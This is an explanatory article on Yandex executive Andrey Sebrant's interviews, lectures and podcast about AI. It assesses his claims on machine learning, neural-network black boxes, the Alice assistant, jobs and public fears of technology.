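# Andrey Sebrant's interviews and podcast appearances on AI

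## Who Andrey Sebrant is and where he has spoken about AI

Andrey Sebrant is a Russian marketing executive and former laser physicist who worked at Yandex, the company behind Russia's main search engine, from 2004 until at least March 2023. During those years he also began explaining artificial intelligence to students, advertisers and podcast listeners, mostly in Russian. He spoke as a Yandex insider with scientific training, but he worked in marketing, and other people built most of the systems he discussed.

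### From laser physics to Yandex

According to *Andrey Sebrant*, a speaker biography from the Webit technology conference, he researched laser physics in the late 1980s. When the internet reached Russia, he went to work in the industry, running marketing at GlasNet, one of the country's first internet providers, and editing the Russian pages of the US portal About.com. In 2002 he became editor-in-chief of the Russian Journal of Internet Marketing. Yandex hired him in 2004 as director of special projects in its marketing department and made him director of product marketing in 2008, a job that included strategic planning, product development and market research.

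Webcertain's *Discovering Opportunities In AI And Machine Learning*, the web page for the search-marketing agency's recorded interview with him, adds that he is a doctor of physics and a board member of IAB Russia, a trade body for online advertising. He has also lectured at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university with which Yandex set up a computer science faculty in 2014. ITMO.NEWS's *On podcasts and “progressorship”*, an interview on the news site of ITMO University in St Petersburg, mentions this teaching, and the interviewer counts him among the "patriarchs" of Russian IT.

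His later job titles are less clear. Yandex still called him director of product marketing in August 2017. ITMO.NEWS called him "director of marketing services" in its announcement of his 28 March 2023 talk and in its main report of the event, but "director for strategic marketing" in a companion article about the same day. These may well be two English translations of one Russian title. The dated titles end there, and his position in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

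### What Yandex sells, and his interest in it

Yandex launched its search engine in 1997 and, according to its *History*, has since expanded into everyday services in Russia, including taxis, maps, grocery delivery, a marketplace, music, a bank and smart speakers. It added MatrixNet, its own machine-learning method, to its search engine in 2009, and opened Yandex Data Factory in 2014 to sell such techniques to other companies. In July 2024, more than a year after Sebrant's last documented appearance, Yandex's Dutch parent company completed the sale of most of the Russian business to a group of Russian investors.

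Sebrant had a stake in the subject because he was describing technology that his employer sells, sometimes at sales events. Yandex (2017) put him on the programme of its Expert Summit, a conference for advertisers and partners in London and Berlin, alongside workshops on video advertising and on selling to Russian online shoppers. His recorded interview there covered progress in AI and machine learning and "the opportunities they offer businesses".

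Yandex has earned little from AI as a separate product. According to AK&M's *Revenue of Yandex B2B Tech according to IFRS in 2025* (2026), Yandex AI Studio, the company's platform of AI tools for businesses, earned 2 billion roubles in 2025, nearly double the previous year's figure, while the whole group took in about 1.5 trillion. Yandex's larger stake in AI has always been in search, advertising and other services that use machine learning, whether or not customers notice. Investment in AI also contributed to a 46% fall in earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in Yandex's personal services segment in the third quarter of 2026, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» потерял в прибыли из-за увлечений ИИ и музыкой* (2026), though the same measure rose 12% for the company as a whole.

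### Speaking for the company before AI

Before AI was his main subject, Sebrant gave an interview to the Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC), a Moscow foreign-policy think tank, in which he explained why a marketing director would take up teaching. The interview is undated, but it mentions a meeting of BRICS IT ministers on 22 October, which suggests it took place in late 2015.

Sebrant told Maria Smekalova, RIAC's website editor, that Yandex sold internet advertising, a technical product that kept changing and on which universities had no textbooks. A television channel can rely on a few dozen big advertisers, but Yandex depended on hundreds of thousands of buyers, many of them small firms. Buyers who did not understand the tools would be disappointed and never come back, so Yandex had to educate them. It also ran courses for talented programmers it might one day hire and for outside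 developers who built services using Yandex's maps and other tools.

Seen this way, his later talks on machine learning look like the same work with a new subject. The argument also gives some reason to trust him more than an ordinary salesman, since he says overselling loses the company customers. That risk discourages overselling to advertisers, who can see in their own accounts whether a campaign worked. It is a much weaker check on claims about the future of jobs or public attitudes to machines, because customers are unlikely to leave over those.

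As a spokesman, he was guarded on some subjects and blunt on others. He called Yandex "translocal" rather than "global", a term he credited to its co-founder Arkady Volozh. It meant using the same technology as Western companies but fitting it to local habits. For example, he said Yandex had included fixed-route minibuses in its transport app because Russians depend on them, while a foreign company would know only about buses. When Smekalova asked whether Yandex planned to offer its services to Chinese users, he said the company did not like to talk about its plans. When she asked whether the Ukraine crisis had strained its staff, he replied that its corporate culture kept politics, a personal matter, out of work. He was more open about competitors, saying that Yandex had nothing to learn in Europe. He also called its experience in Turkey, where it had won about 7% of the desktop market from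 Google, a clear test of its competitiveness, though 7% is a small share to support that claim.

He was also blunt about academics. He said Yandex felt responsible for the personal data that people entrusted to it, but sociologists and economists had no idea how much of it there was, and outside research institutes had proved too "imperceptive" to work with.

The passage most relevant to his later subject is about ranking. If someone clicks on a search result and never returns to the query, Yandex treats that as a vote for the site. If they come straight back and try the next link, the first was probably not what they wanted. Sebrant preferred these implicit votes to stars and "likes", which he thought people give on impulse, and he said there were hundreds of such factors. He also said there was "little doubt" that a user who does not come back has found the answer, which is too strong because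 some will have given up.

Clicks like these can be used as training data for machine learning, and by late 2015 MatrixNet had been part of Yandex search for about six years. But the terms "machine learning" and "artificial intelligence" don't appear in the interview, where Sebrant spoke of algorithms and ratings. Less than two years later, he was giving talks mainly about AI.

### The technology he had to explain

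Machine learning means building a program by having it find patterns in examples, instead of writing its rules by hand. A handwritten search engine would need a long list of rules, such as moving a page up if the query appears in its title and down if it is mostly adverts. With machine learning, engineers start with a formula full of adjustable numbers. They collect queries for which they already know the good answers, let the formula rank the pages, measure how far its order is from the right one, and have a computer change the numbers slightly to reduce the error. After enough rounds, the formula also works on queries that were not among the examples. In a 2017 lecture reported by ITMO.NEWS, Sebrant's everyday examples of machine learning included search engines and the automatic checks that run before a card payment goes through. The method depends on the quality of its examples, a problem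 Sebrant illustrated with medicine. He told ITMO.NEWS in an early 2018 interview that most cardiograms were still on paper, and that even a digital one is of little use for training unless someone has also recorded the treatment and the patient's long-term outcome. The data has to include failures as well as successes, and collecting it can take years.

A neural network is a machine-learning system made of many simple connected units. Each unit receives some numbers, multiplies each by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. One unit can do almost nothing, but many thousands of them in layers can recognise a face or compare the meanings of two texts, once training has set the connection strengths. To compare meanings, the network turns each text into a semantic vector, a list of numbers built so that texts with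 similar meanings get similar lists. A page can then match a query with which it shares no words. Yandex brought this into search with Palekh in 2016, which compared the meaning of a query with the title of a web page, and then with Korolyov in 2017, which took in the whole page. Sebrant said Yandex used 300 numbers for each query, none of which stands for anything that has a name in human language. This is one reason why people call neural networks black boxes, meaning that even their makers often cannot explain how they produced a result.

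Large language models are neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Given the beginning of a sentence, the model assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Training compares this prediction with the word that actually followed and adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, billions of times over. To write, the model picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and repeats the process. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, is a chatbot built on such a model, with further training to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Earlier that year, Yandex had published YaLM 100B, which it described as the largest openly available model of its type at the time. YandexGPT followed in 2023. These models predict the next word without checking whether the sentence is true, and when Yandex built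 YandexGPT into its voice assistant, it warned users of occasional factual errors. Yandex also offers an AI search that looks up web pages and condenses them into one answer, which it markets with the claim "Yandex AI doesn't make things up." Looking things up does reduce errors, but a model can still misstate what a page says.

Alice (sometimes spelled "Alisa" in English) is Yandex's voice assistant, and it was probably the first machine-learning system that many people in Sebrant's audiences had talked to. Yandex launched it in 2017 and put it in a smart speaker in 2018. In early 2018, as Sebrant described it, Alice had a chat mode, which mostly joked and answered questions poorly, and a search mode, which found links and read out encyclopedia articles but was dull to talk to. The user had to tell it to switch between them. The chat mode was trained on hundreds of thousands of conversations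 between internet users, which he said was why Yandex received complaints that Alice was rude. Yandex added language models to Alice in 2023 with YandexGPT. In July 2026, according to CNews' *«Яндекс» объединяет команды вокруг «Алисы AI» и назначает нового руководителя «Поиска»* (2026), the company formed a single cross-functional organisation around the product, which is now called Alice AI.

### What survives of his appearances

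Sebrant's documented appearances run from about 2015 to 2023, though several of the dates are inferred. The early 2018 date of one interview, for instance, is based on its references to a recent Davos discussion of a McKinsey forecast about job losses and to the launch of Korolyov the previous August.

| Date | Occasion | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Probably late 2015 | Interview with RIAC | Full text in English, with a Russian version |
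| 20 and 22 June 2017 | Talk and interview for the Yandex Expert Summit, London and Berlin | Video only |
| Undated | Interview on AI in marketing for Webcertain | Recording only, with a short description |
| 2017 | Lecture reported by ITMO.NEWS | English summary with some quotations |
| Probably early 2018 | Interview with ITMO.NEWS about a lecture | English text of the interview; Russian video of the lecture |
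| Probably about 2021 | Interview with ITMO.NEWS at an open recording of his own podcast | English text of the interview |
| 28 March 2023 | ChatGPT meetup at ITMO, with Sebrant as moderator | Reports in English by ITMO.NEWS; full livestream in Russian |

The table may list one interview twice. Webcertain's description of its interview closely matches Yandex's description of the one from the Expert Summit, including the point about Yandex being early to adopt new technologies in Russia.

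The three interviews are the best sources because they give Sebrant's answers at length. The 2017 lecture report mixes the reporter's retelling with Sebrant's own argument and uses few quotation marks, so only the quoted sentences can safely be attributed to him. The main report of the 2023 meetup mostly covers Alexander Krainov, who was then in charge of developing AI technologies at Yandex, and includes only one direct quotation from Sebrant. Sebrant started his own podcast after growing bored with the questions on other people's podcasts, and the interview from about 2021 covers only a little of what he said on it.

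Translation is a further problem, since Sebrant gave most of these talks and interviews in Russian. ITMO.NEWS does not seem to have checked its English very closely, since the last line of the 2018 interview misspells his name as "Serbant". In the same text, Alice is sometimes "she" and sometimes "it", and the pronoun changes within two of his answers. In Russian, both the name Alisa and the usual word for a neural network are feminine, so the English pronouns don't show whether Sebrant was talking about the assistant as if it were a person.

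## The 2017 lecture and the 2018 interview: machines as partners, and why people distrust them

In his 2017 lecture, Sebrant argued that psychology, more than technology or money, was keeping machines out of human jobs, and he repeated the point in an interview a few months later. ITMO.NEWS reported the lecture some time before a Moscow science film festival that autumn. The interview, *Andrey Sebrant On Machine Learning, Public Confidence and Relevant Education*, probably dates from between the Davos meeting in late January 2018 and 22 February. ITMO.NEWS seems to number its articles in order, and the interview has a lower number than the site's report of a lecture by Herman Gref, head of the Russian bank Sberbank, which an index page dates to 22 February.

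### Equal partners

In the lecture, Sebrant traced the problem to school. Computer science classes taught that a person works out a method and writes it down as a list of orders for the computer to follow. Someone who learned this finds it hard to picture a machine working out its own method. In ITMO.NEWS's retelling, discussions of the subject tend to end with the claim that people have souls and prefrontal cortexes while machines have only silicon.

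Sebrant suggested thinking instead of a child picking up a foreign language. Children play with others, read graffiti, listen to cartoons and eventually start to speak, without anyone teaching them tenses or conjugations. A neural network also learns from examples, and like the child it can do the task without being able to explain the rules. The comparison is a good way to describe training to newcomers, but it is a weaker reason to trust the result. Listeners notice at once when a child gets a sentence wrong, but a network can fail on cases nobody thought to check. It also usually needs far more examples than a child does.

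Sebrant's evidence for partnership was an album with lyrics by a neural network that could imitate a chosen songwriter. The Yandex analysts Ivan Yamschikov and Alexei Tikhonov had the idea in 2016, and the album, *404*, came out under the band name Neyronnaya Oborona ("Neural Defense"). In 2017 a Yandex network also wrote a melody in the style of the composer Alexander Scriabin. Sebrant called this "direct proof" that machines are "our equal partners in regard to intellectual activity".

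The album proves less than that. Two people came up with the project, and the network supplied words in a style that a human songwriter had already invented. That is a real contribution to intellectual work, but an equal partner would also help decide what was worth making. Still, the idea of partnership has lasted. In October 2026, ITMO.NEWS introduced its highlights of an education conference by describing AI as "a full-on thinking partner", though it left asking questions and setting goals to people.

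Another claim in the lecture is hard to reconcile with partnership. Sebrant said that throughout history, machines have kept taking over more of the work humans do. If that continues, a partnership in any given job may only be a stage on the way to replacement. Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who won the 2002 Nobel memorial prize in economics, drew this conclusion. He had discussed machine intelligence with Sebrant around the start of 2018, and in November 2018 he gave a public interview to the economist Tyler Cowen, the Conversations with Tyler episode *Daniel Kahneman on Cutting Through the Noise* (2018).

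In an exchange reprinted in New Savanna's *Kahneman on AI, machine learning and common sense, and sunk costs* (2018), Cowen asked Kahneman whether machines would always need people to work with them. Kahneman called the idea "an illusion" and gave chess as an example. Garry Kasparov, after losing to a computer, maintained that a grandmaster and a program together would be stronger than either alone. Kahneman said this had been true for a while but no longer was, because the programs do not need the grandmasters. The partnership Sebrant describes could last longer in art than it did in chess, because songwriting has no fixed rules or clear winner.

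### Which jobs he thought would last

Sebrant did expect machines to replace people in some work. He said the algorithm would cooperate with the musician or artist on jobs that need a good deal of creativity and take over the rest. His own example, *404*, shows that this is a poor guide, because the network wrote the lyrics, and writing lyrics is creative work.

He also thought jobs that depend on emotional intelligence, such as psychologist and nanny, were fairly safe. He thought the same of jobs that do not exist yet, because machines have to learn from examples of people's work and a new job has none. That protection is temporary, though, since the first people to do a new job start producing the examples.

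ITMO.NEWS closed its report with his four rules for "survival". The first is to be ready to learn and relearn all your life, because many occupations will not last as long as a person does. The second is to excel in teams of creative people and creative machines. The third is to know how to teach algorithms as well as people. The fourth is to have the courage to hand tasks to machines and the wisdom to tell which tasks suit whom. This last rule is probably the most useful and the hardest to follow, because many jobs mix routine tasks with ones that need creativity or emotional intelligence.

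In the 2018 interview, ITMO.NEWS asked Sebrant how to reassure workers about a McKinsey forecast that up to 800 million people might lose their jobs by 2030. He gave call centres as an example. Many organisations, including Yandex, had begun to replace operators with robots, and he said he had never met anyone whose childhood dream was to be a call-centre operator. These workers might become drone operators instead, which he thought could be far more exciting and would take only a couple of months to learn.

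Sebrant mentioned Elena, a robot consultant that the mobile company Megafon had built on Yandex technology. In a talk reported in ITMO.NEWS's *The Atlas of Emerging Jobs*, Kermen Mandzhieva said Elena took 30% of calls and could process up to 100 requests an hour, working alongside human staff. Sebrant admitted that many callers still asked Elena for a person.

Sebrant shows that call-centre work is dull, but he gives no reason to think that there will be as many drone jobs as call-centre jobs, or that they will be in the same towns and pay as much. By his own rule from 2017, routine drone flying is uncreative and should go to a machine too. His employer, Yandex, was already testing two self-driving cars that year, according to its *History*.

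He told students who wanted to work in technology that employers would increasingly want people with a second specialism unrelated to their first, such as art history for a programmer or some computer science for someone in personnel. This advice came from a book that Microsoft had published about a month earlier. He added that a brilliant programmer whom colleagues cannot stand is of little use on serious projects, and that people will like a good programmer more if he also plays the guitar well. He also criticised parents for wanting their children to become improved copies of themselves, when the children will live in a different world.

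Nearly eight years later another Yandex executive, Valery Stromov, the head of Alice and smart devices, gave ITMO students a very different list when he spoke about the skills AI engineers need. According to *Crucial skills for AI engineers today*, which ITMO.NEWS published on 17 December 2025, he wanted engineers who could make code run efficiently on graphics processors, spread a model over many machines and design its memory. Unlike Sebrant, he did not mention art history or the guitar, but he shared Sebrant's first rule, that the learning never stops.

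### Cautious managers and machines as gods

Sebrant saw two obstacles to machine learning in industry, medicine and public services. One was missing data, as with the cardiograms kept on paper. The other was management. He used the popular term "digital transformation" to mean reorganising an institution so that algorithms can make some of its important decisions. He asked students to imagine that they had built a system and proved it worked well, but the boss let it choose only from a list of decisions he had personally approved. In that case, Sebrant said, the company had wasted its money on the hardware, programmers and training.

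"Wasted" is too strong, because a system that reliably picks the best of twenty approved options can still be worth having, and a manager who is accountable for the outcome has reason to want a list. But the company loses any good option that nobody had thought of, and finding such options may be why it wanted machine learning in the first place.

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, expects AI to keep improving quickly but argues that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. It calls for institutions to reform, and Sebrant's example supports a similar conclusion, since he blamed the waste on the organisation's managerial procedures. Russian companies have at least stopped refusing the technology. In September 2026 ITMO.NEWS reported that around 70% of the country's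 major companies used generative AI in at least one business process. By then Yandex was helping to train "chief AI officers", whose job is to make sure that AI earns money and is more than a "trendy toy".

When the interviewer suggested that many young people, as well as older managers, were contemptuous of the technology, Sebrant agreed and blamed journalists for turning every machine's mistake into a world-shaking event. He then described his conversation with Kahneman, who, by his account, believed that the people who protest most against machines taking important decisions are making gods of them, expecting perfect accuracy and quick solutions to problems that people have been working on for decades.

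Sebrant is the only source for this remark, and the English text makes it hard to separate Kahneman's opinion from Sebrant's. The remark does fit with what Kahneman said at a conference on AI in September 2017. According to a rough transcript in Equitable Growth's *Must-Watch*, he agreed that deep learning on a mass of data will find out much more than a theory will.

Some critics do make the mistake the remark describes, comparing a machine with perfection instead of with the doctor or clerk who would otherwise decide. But others have different objections. For example, a patient may accept that a program makes fewer errors than the average doctor and still want to know who is responsible for a wrong diagnosis, or how to challenge it. Sebrant did not discuss objections like these in the interview. He may have done so in his undated recording for Webcertain, whose description lists the risks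 of implementing AI as a topic.

No published response to the lecture or the interview is known. Sebrant described reactions only to products, from callers who wanted a person instead of Elena and from users who complained about Alice.

### The 300-number query and the black box

The interviewer suggested that people also distrust neural networks, especially in medicine, because nobody can say how they reach their results, and asked whether it was really impossible to explain. Sebrant replied that this, too, was a psychological problem. He gave the example of the 300-number semantic vector that Yandex's search engine attaches to each query. A schoolchild can understand a vector in two or three dimensions, he said, but nobody can picture a space with even five.

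A much smaller example, invented for illustration, shows what such a vector is for. Suppose that each text gets three numbers instead of 300. A query about a dripping tap gets a = (0.8, 0.6, 0), a page on mending leaky faucets gets b = (0.6, 0.8, 0), and a page about cheap flights gets c = (0, 0, 1). All three vectors have length 1 (for a, 0.8² + 0.6² = 1). A common way to measure how similar two of them are is to multiply the numbers in matching positions and add up the results:

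a · b = (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.6 × 0.8) + (0 × 0) = 0.96

a · c = (0.8 × 0) + (0.6 × 0) + (0 × 1) = 0

A score of 1 means that the vectors point in exactly the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The search engine can therefore rank the faucet page far above the flights page, even though "dripping tap" and "leaky faucets" have no words in common. With 300 numbers, the engine adds up 300 products instead of three, and people can follow the sum without picturing the space. Explaining why training gave the query those particular numbers is much harder.

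Sebrant's claim that no axis stands for anything with a name in human language is better supported. If all three vectors are rotated by 45 degrees around the third axis, they become roughly a = (0.14, 0.99, 0), b = (−0.14, 0.99, 0) and c = (0, 0, 1). The first two numbers in a and b have changed, but the similarities are still 0.96 and 0. A system that uses only the similarities works equally well either way, so training does not favor lining up an axis with an idea such as "plumbing".

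Interpretability research, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, has made these networks look less mysterious than they did in 2018. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that individual neurons, the simple units of a network, are mostly understandable. He estimated that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Anthropic researchers found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

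These findings do not contradict what Sebrant said about search vectors, but they are evidence against treating his 300 nameless axes as typical of everything inside a network. A network typically applies a further mathematical step to each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' values as in the example would change what the network does. A neuron is therefore more likely than a search axis to have a distinct function. Sebrant thought that specialists could work out why a machine gave a particular result, with perhaps a year's effort. Knowing the main function of most neurons should help with that, though explaining a particular diagnosis to a patient would still require more.

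He also compared neural networks to smartphones. At his lecture he had asked who understood the wave function of an electron, which phones depend on to work. Very few people did, and the others were happy not to know as long as the phone worked. In that sense, he said, a phone is also a black box.

The comparison works only for users. Phone users can do without the physics because specialists understand it. Engineers can calculate how a transistor will behave before anyone makes it, and can usually find the cause when one fails. In 2018 nobody could do the same for a large neural network. Sebrant's example of a child learning a language has the same limit, since the child cannot explain the grammar but a linguist can. Sebrant could have made a better case from track records. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do, and good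 trials could justify relying on a neural network in the same way.

### His forecasts for Alice

Sebrant also told his 2017 audience that people in technology companies make better predictions than outsiders because they know which projects are already under way. His example was the board game Go. In 2014, staff at *Wired* and the *Wall Street Journal* said that a machine would need at least ten more years to win, but in 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol. One bad forecast by journalists is weak evidence for a general rule. Sebrant's forecasts about Alice are a better test, since his own company was building it.

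In early 2018 Alice could keep up a conversation but could not return to something said ten exchanges earlier. If a user asked Alice to find her husband, moved on to fishing and then asked about the husband again, the reply did not reflect the first request. Sebrant said that getting machines to understand context would take years. For Alice, he said, the problem was "entirely" one of computing power, which Yandex did not yet have.

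Sebrant was right about how long this would take. More than five years later, in May 2023, Yandex gave Alice a new mode, based on YandexGPT, for writing texts and developing ideas, and said that the mode did not yet consider previous responses. Yandex said this only about the new mode, so the rest of Alice may have made progress. According to Yandex's *History*, YandexGPT could take context into account by the end of 2023. Sebrant had also expected Alice's chat and search modes to merge until users hardly noticed the difference, but in May 2023 people still had to say "Alice, let's get creative!" to reach the new mode.

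He was only partly right about the cause. Yandex did need more computing power, and by 2021 it had three of the most powerful supercomputers in Russia. But in 2020 it also adopted the transformer, a newer neural network design, to analyse text. It also refined YandexGPT on hundreds of thousands of well-written answers, which were better examples of conversation than the internet chats that had made Alice rude.

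Sebrant made his other forecast in response to users' complaints that Alice spoke to everyone the same way and never learned what interested them. He said that 50 million custom Alices would be too complex and too expensive. He said Yandex knew how to build a single Alice within a year or two that everyone would like, but he saw no way to make a personal one in that time.

That forecast held easily. In his lecture of late 2025, Stromov still counted memory for the details of a user's life among the things engineers would have to learn to build. The assistant would remember what someone had asked a year ago, when their relatives' birthdays were and which presents they had already received. His method would avoid the expense that worried Sebrant. It would not need a separate Alice for each of about 47 million users, because the system would pick out the facts that best describe a person's life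 and use them in every request. Whether Alice has such a memory in late 2026 is unconfirmed.

Alice has made clearer progress in carrying out tasks. Later in 2018, according to Realnoe Vremya's *When we started Alice, we thought it was just another experiment, demo* (2018), it could already order a pizza or sign someone up for a language course. By September 2026 Yandex was building agents for Alice, which Pavel Kaplya, its head of product development, described in Computerra's *«Яндекс» пока не планирует запускать полноценных ИИ-агентов в колонках* (2026). His team defines a full agent as one that decides which tools to use, in what order, and when the task is finished. One of the first was a research agent that plans its work, searches for information and writes up an answer.

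An agent can run for several minutes, so Yandex built a system that records each step and lets the agent resume after a failure. Keeping track of context, which Sebrant expected to take years to solve, is now one of many components in these agents. Yandex was not yet planning to put full agents into its smart speakers.

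## His own podcast and his view of fears about technology

Sebrant already had his own podcast, *Sebrant Chatting*, when he held an open recording of it at ITMO University with Alexandr Kapitonov, whom ITMO.NEWS describes as the dean of the university's Faculty of Infocommunication Technologies. Sebrant's interview with ITMO.NEWS on that occasion is mostly about how societies react to new technology, with little about how AI works.

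The interview probably dates from about 2021. Sebrant mentioned an episode he had recorded the previous June with Dimitri Ozerkov, who was still head of contemporary art at the Hermitage, a post he left in October 2022. Sebrant also expected to be back in the city for the St Petersburg International Economic Forum, which organisers cancelled in 2020 and resumed in June 2021.

### Why he started it

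Sebrant said other hosts kept asking him "obvious" questions, such as when robots would enslave humanity or how Yandex's driverless cars would solve the trolley problem. He enjoyed this at first, but then it began to annoy him. When he saw that it would not get better, he decided to talk about the things he wanted to discuss himself.

He carried a recorder and a couple of microphones in his backpack and thought a studio was "overkill", much as a smartphone is enough for a good photograph. He did a little research on guests he did not know well but otherwise had no plan, because he wanted the talk to be like meeting an interesting person and being curious about them. Such conversations are pleasant to listen to but are a poor way to test a forecast, because neither person has prepared to check it.

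The interviewer had heard an episode in which Sebrant predicted what would disappear over the next twenty years, including keyrings. Another episode was about managers. Ozerkov interested him as someone who worked between art and science, and Kapitonov because he called himself a "progressor". The word comes from the Soviet science fiction writers Arkady and Boris Strugatsky, and Sebrant remembered it as meaning someone from an advanced civilisation who tries to raise less developed ones to its level. The Strugatskys had mixed feelings about this work. In their novel *The Time Wanderers* (1985), people on Earth begin to fear that a more advanced civilisation is doing the same to them.

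No published reaction from the podcast's listeners is known. The only documented challenge to Sebrant comes from the ITMO interviewer, a historian by training, who disagreed with him about managers and asked him about the harm technology does.

### The trolley problem and Yandex's cars

The trolley problem goes back to a 1967 paper by the British philosopher Philippa Foot. The driver of a runaway tram can stay on a track where it will kill five people or steer onto another where it will kill one. Most people think the driver should steer onto the track with one person. Yet most also think that a surgeon must not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs, although the numbers are the same. The problem is to explain the difference.

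In the version for driverless cars, the brakes fail and the car must either hit several pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. A human driver would react in an instant, but a manufacturer could decide years in advance what the car should do, which seems to call for a rule. Edmond Awad and colleagues collected about 40 million answers to such dilemmas for *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018). People generally preferred to spare the larger group and the young, but how strongly they did so varied between countries.

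Sebrant had some reason to be tired of the question. A real car can seldom predict who will die if it swerves, and braking hard in its lane is nearly always the best option. But a less dramatic form of the problem comes up on every journey. When a car passes between a cyclist and a lorry, moving away from the cyclist puts its passenger at slightly more risk. Whoever designs or trains the system influences how it divides that risk, even if nobody writes a rule about whom to kill. Sebrant worked for a company that was testing such cars, so he could have given an interesting answer.

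In a talk that ITMO.NEWS published in about early 2019, an unidentified Yandex speaker treated fear of driverless cars as a matter of communication. The speaker said safety statistics would not help because journalists would keep "peddling horror stories", so Yandex had learned to work with people's emotions. The speaker's example was the CES technology show in Las Vegas. Instead of buying a booth, Yandex sent three specialists to the United States a month beforehand. They bought a white Toyota Prius in Boston, drove it to Las Vegas, spent two weeks making it driverless and another two teaching it to drive around the city. Then they invited the video blogger Marques Brownlee for a ride.

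The speaker may not have been Sebrant, though he too had blamed journalists for public distrust in 2018. The trip was clever publicity, but one good ride is almost no evidence of how often a car will crash. Some of the horror stories were also true. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona.

### Managers and gatekeepers

Sebrant had said on his podcast that technology would help get rid of minor managers who only know how to monitor other people's work. The interviewer objected that supervisors had survived every technological revolution since the wheel, and asked why this one would be different. Sebrant replied that society had always changed and had never rolled back. That does not answer the question, because a society can change and still have supervisors.

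The Yandex talk has a better argument, that machine learning makes most of the staff in the commonly imagined company of the future unnecessary. Many people, the speaker said, imagine a company full of sensors, where data scientists turn the measurements into reports, managers use the reports to make decisions, and programmers put the decisions into code. With machine learning, an algorithm can go straight from the measurements to the decision. The speaker admitted that no company worked this way and put this down to psychology, saying that bosses are reluctant to hire anyone more capable than themselves.

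Companies also need some managers because an algorithm optimizes for whatever figure it is given, and somebody has to choose that figure and notice when it stops matching what the company wants. This probably doesn't protect the jobs of the managers Sebrant had in mind, because software can do their checking for them. For workers, such software may mean more supervision, as it does for couriers whose delivery apps track them by the minute.

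When the interviewer asked how technology was changing the structure of the world, Sebrant answered "transparency". He said the media used to decide what people read and watched, like a clerk who opened doors to some and closed them to others. Then Donald Trump got a Twitter account, and the clerks were left guarding doors with no walls around them. Sebrant saw the same struggle over money, where cryptocurrencies were starting to intrude on central banks. He doubted that cryptocurrencies would succeed, and so far he has been right.

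Trump turned out to be an awkward example, because Twitter permanently suspended his account in January 2021 and restored it in November 2022 only because the company's new owner wanted him there. Sebrant also called the change a "redistribution of power", which is more accurate than saying that the walls had gone. Power went both to ordinary people with something to say and to the companies that rank and remove what they say.

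Sebrant's own employer, Yandex, was one of these companies, and the Russian state had power over it. Since 2017, Russian law has made large news aggregators responsible for the accuracy of the stories they show, unless the stories come from registered media. Yandex's news service therefore dropped unregistered outlets. In 2022, Yandex sold the service to VK, another Russian internet company.

### Whether anyone should stop it

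Sebrant said he had been at several Western conferences where respected intellectuals called for every effort to stop the development of Facebook, Google and programming in general, because otherwise society would change forever. He agreed that it would, but thought they were wrong to want to preserve the existing society no matter what when it no longer suited the stage the economy had reached.

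People who defended the values of liberal democracy against such changes reminded him of the Marx–Engels–Lenin Institute in the Soviet Union, where he had heard that communism was the pinnacle of human development and that only small improvements would follow. He doubted that human development had any pinnacle. He said that people today can't describe what comes next, just as nobody living under feudalism could have described developed capitalism.

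The comparison is funny and also ironic, perhaps unintentionally. Sebrant rejected the Soviet claim to have reached the end of history, but he kept much of Marx's theory of what drives history. Marx argued in the 1859 preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy* that a social order has to give way once it no longer fits the economy.

He took a similar view of universities. Some had changed what they taught, and he liked the practice of accepting a student's startup in place of a thesis. But he thought a university that was doing well financially had no need to change anything fundamental, and would do so only when other kinds of training began to take its students.

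Even if no form of society is final, some changes are worse than others, and people may be right to resist them. Sebrant himself judged changes in fields he knew. He complained that startups had once been a means of self-fulfilment for enthusiasts, but most had become financial instruments for returning money to investors. Asked whether there was no longer a place for romance, he answered that there was "no longer a place for sense", because a startup that solves no problem for its users makes nobody happier. A critic of Facebook could make a similar complaint about a network that makes its money by holding people's attention.

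His point about feudalism also undermines his own argument. If nobody can foresee the next form of society, nobody can promise that it will be better, which is a reason to make changes that people can reverse. Stopping one technology also doesn't mean freezing everything else. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and people continued to buy refrigerators.

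Sebrant opposed halting technology, which was the closest he came in the interview to a view on governing it. He did not discuss milder measures, such as safety tests or making companies pay for the harm they cause, which most critics of technology companies would accept long before trying to stop programming.

### The farming comparison

The interviewer brought up a "new Luddism", the complaint that every new delivery app wipes out ten food stalls nearby. Sebrant said people had been hearing this for hundreds of years. Once, 80% of the population worked to feed the country, and farming was part of their ethics as well as their living. Machines replaced the small plots, and in developed countries peasants are now less than 10% of the population and produce enough to export. He admitted that some people took to drink when machines replaced horses, but said there was "no moral catastrophe".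 He was sure that those who moved to the cities had richer and more interesting lives than their ancestors who ploughed. He said some shopkeepers would lose their shops, though not all at once, and their children might look back on shopkeeping as people now look back on ploughing at dawn.

The long-run part of this is right, but the people in the middle had a harder time than he allowed. The economic historian Robert Allen studied them in *Engels' Pause* (2009), which he named after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen compared what the average British worker produced with what the average wage could buy:

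| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
|---|---|---|
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Someone who started work at 15 in 1790 would have been 65 in 1840, so the pause could last a whole working life. In Allen's explanation, the new machines made capital more profitable, and owners took a growing share of income. They reinvested much of it, and eventually there was enough capital for wages to catch up. Economic historians dispute how bad the pause was, and Gregory Clark's wage estimates rise faster than those Allen used.

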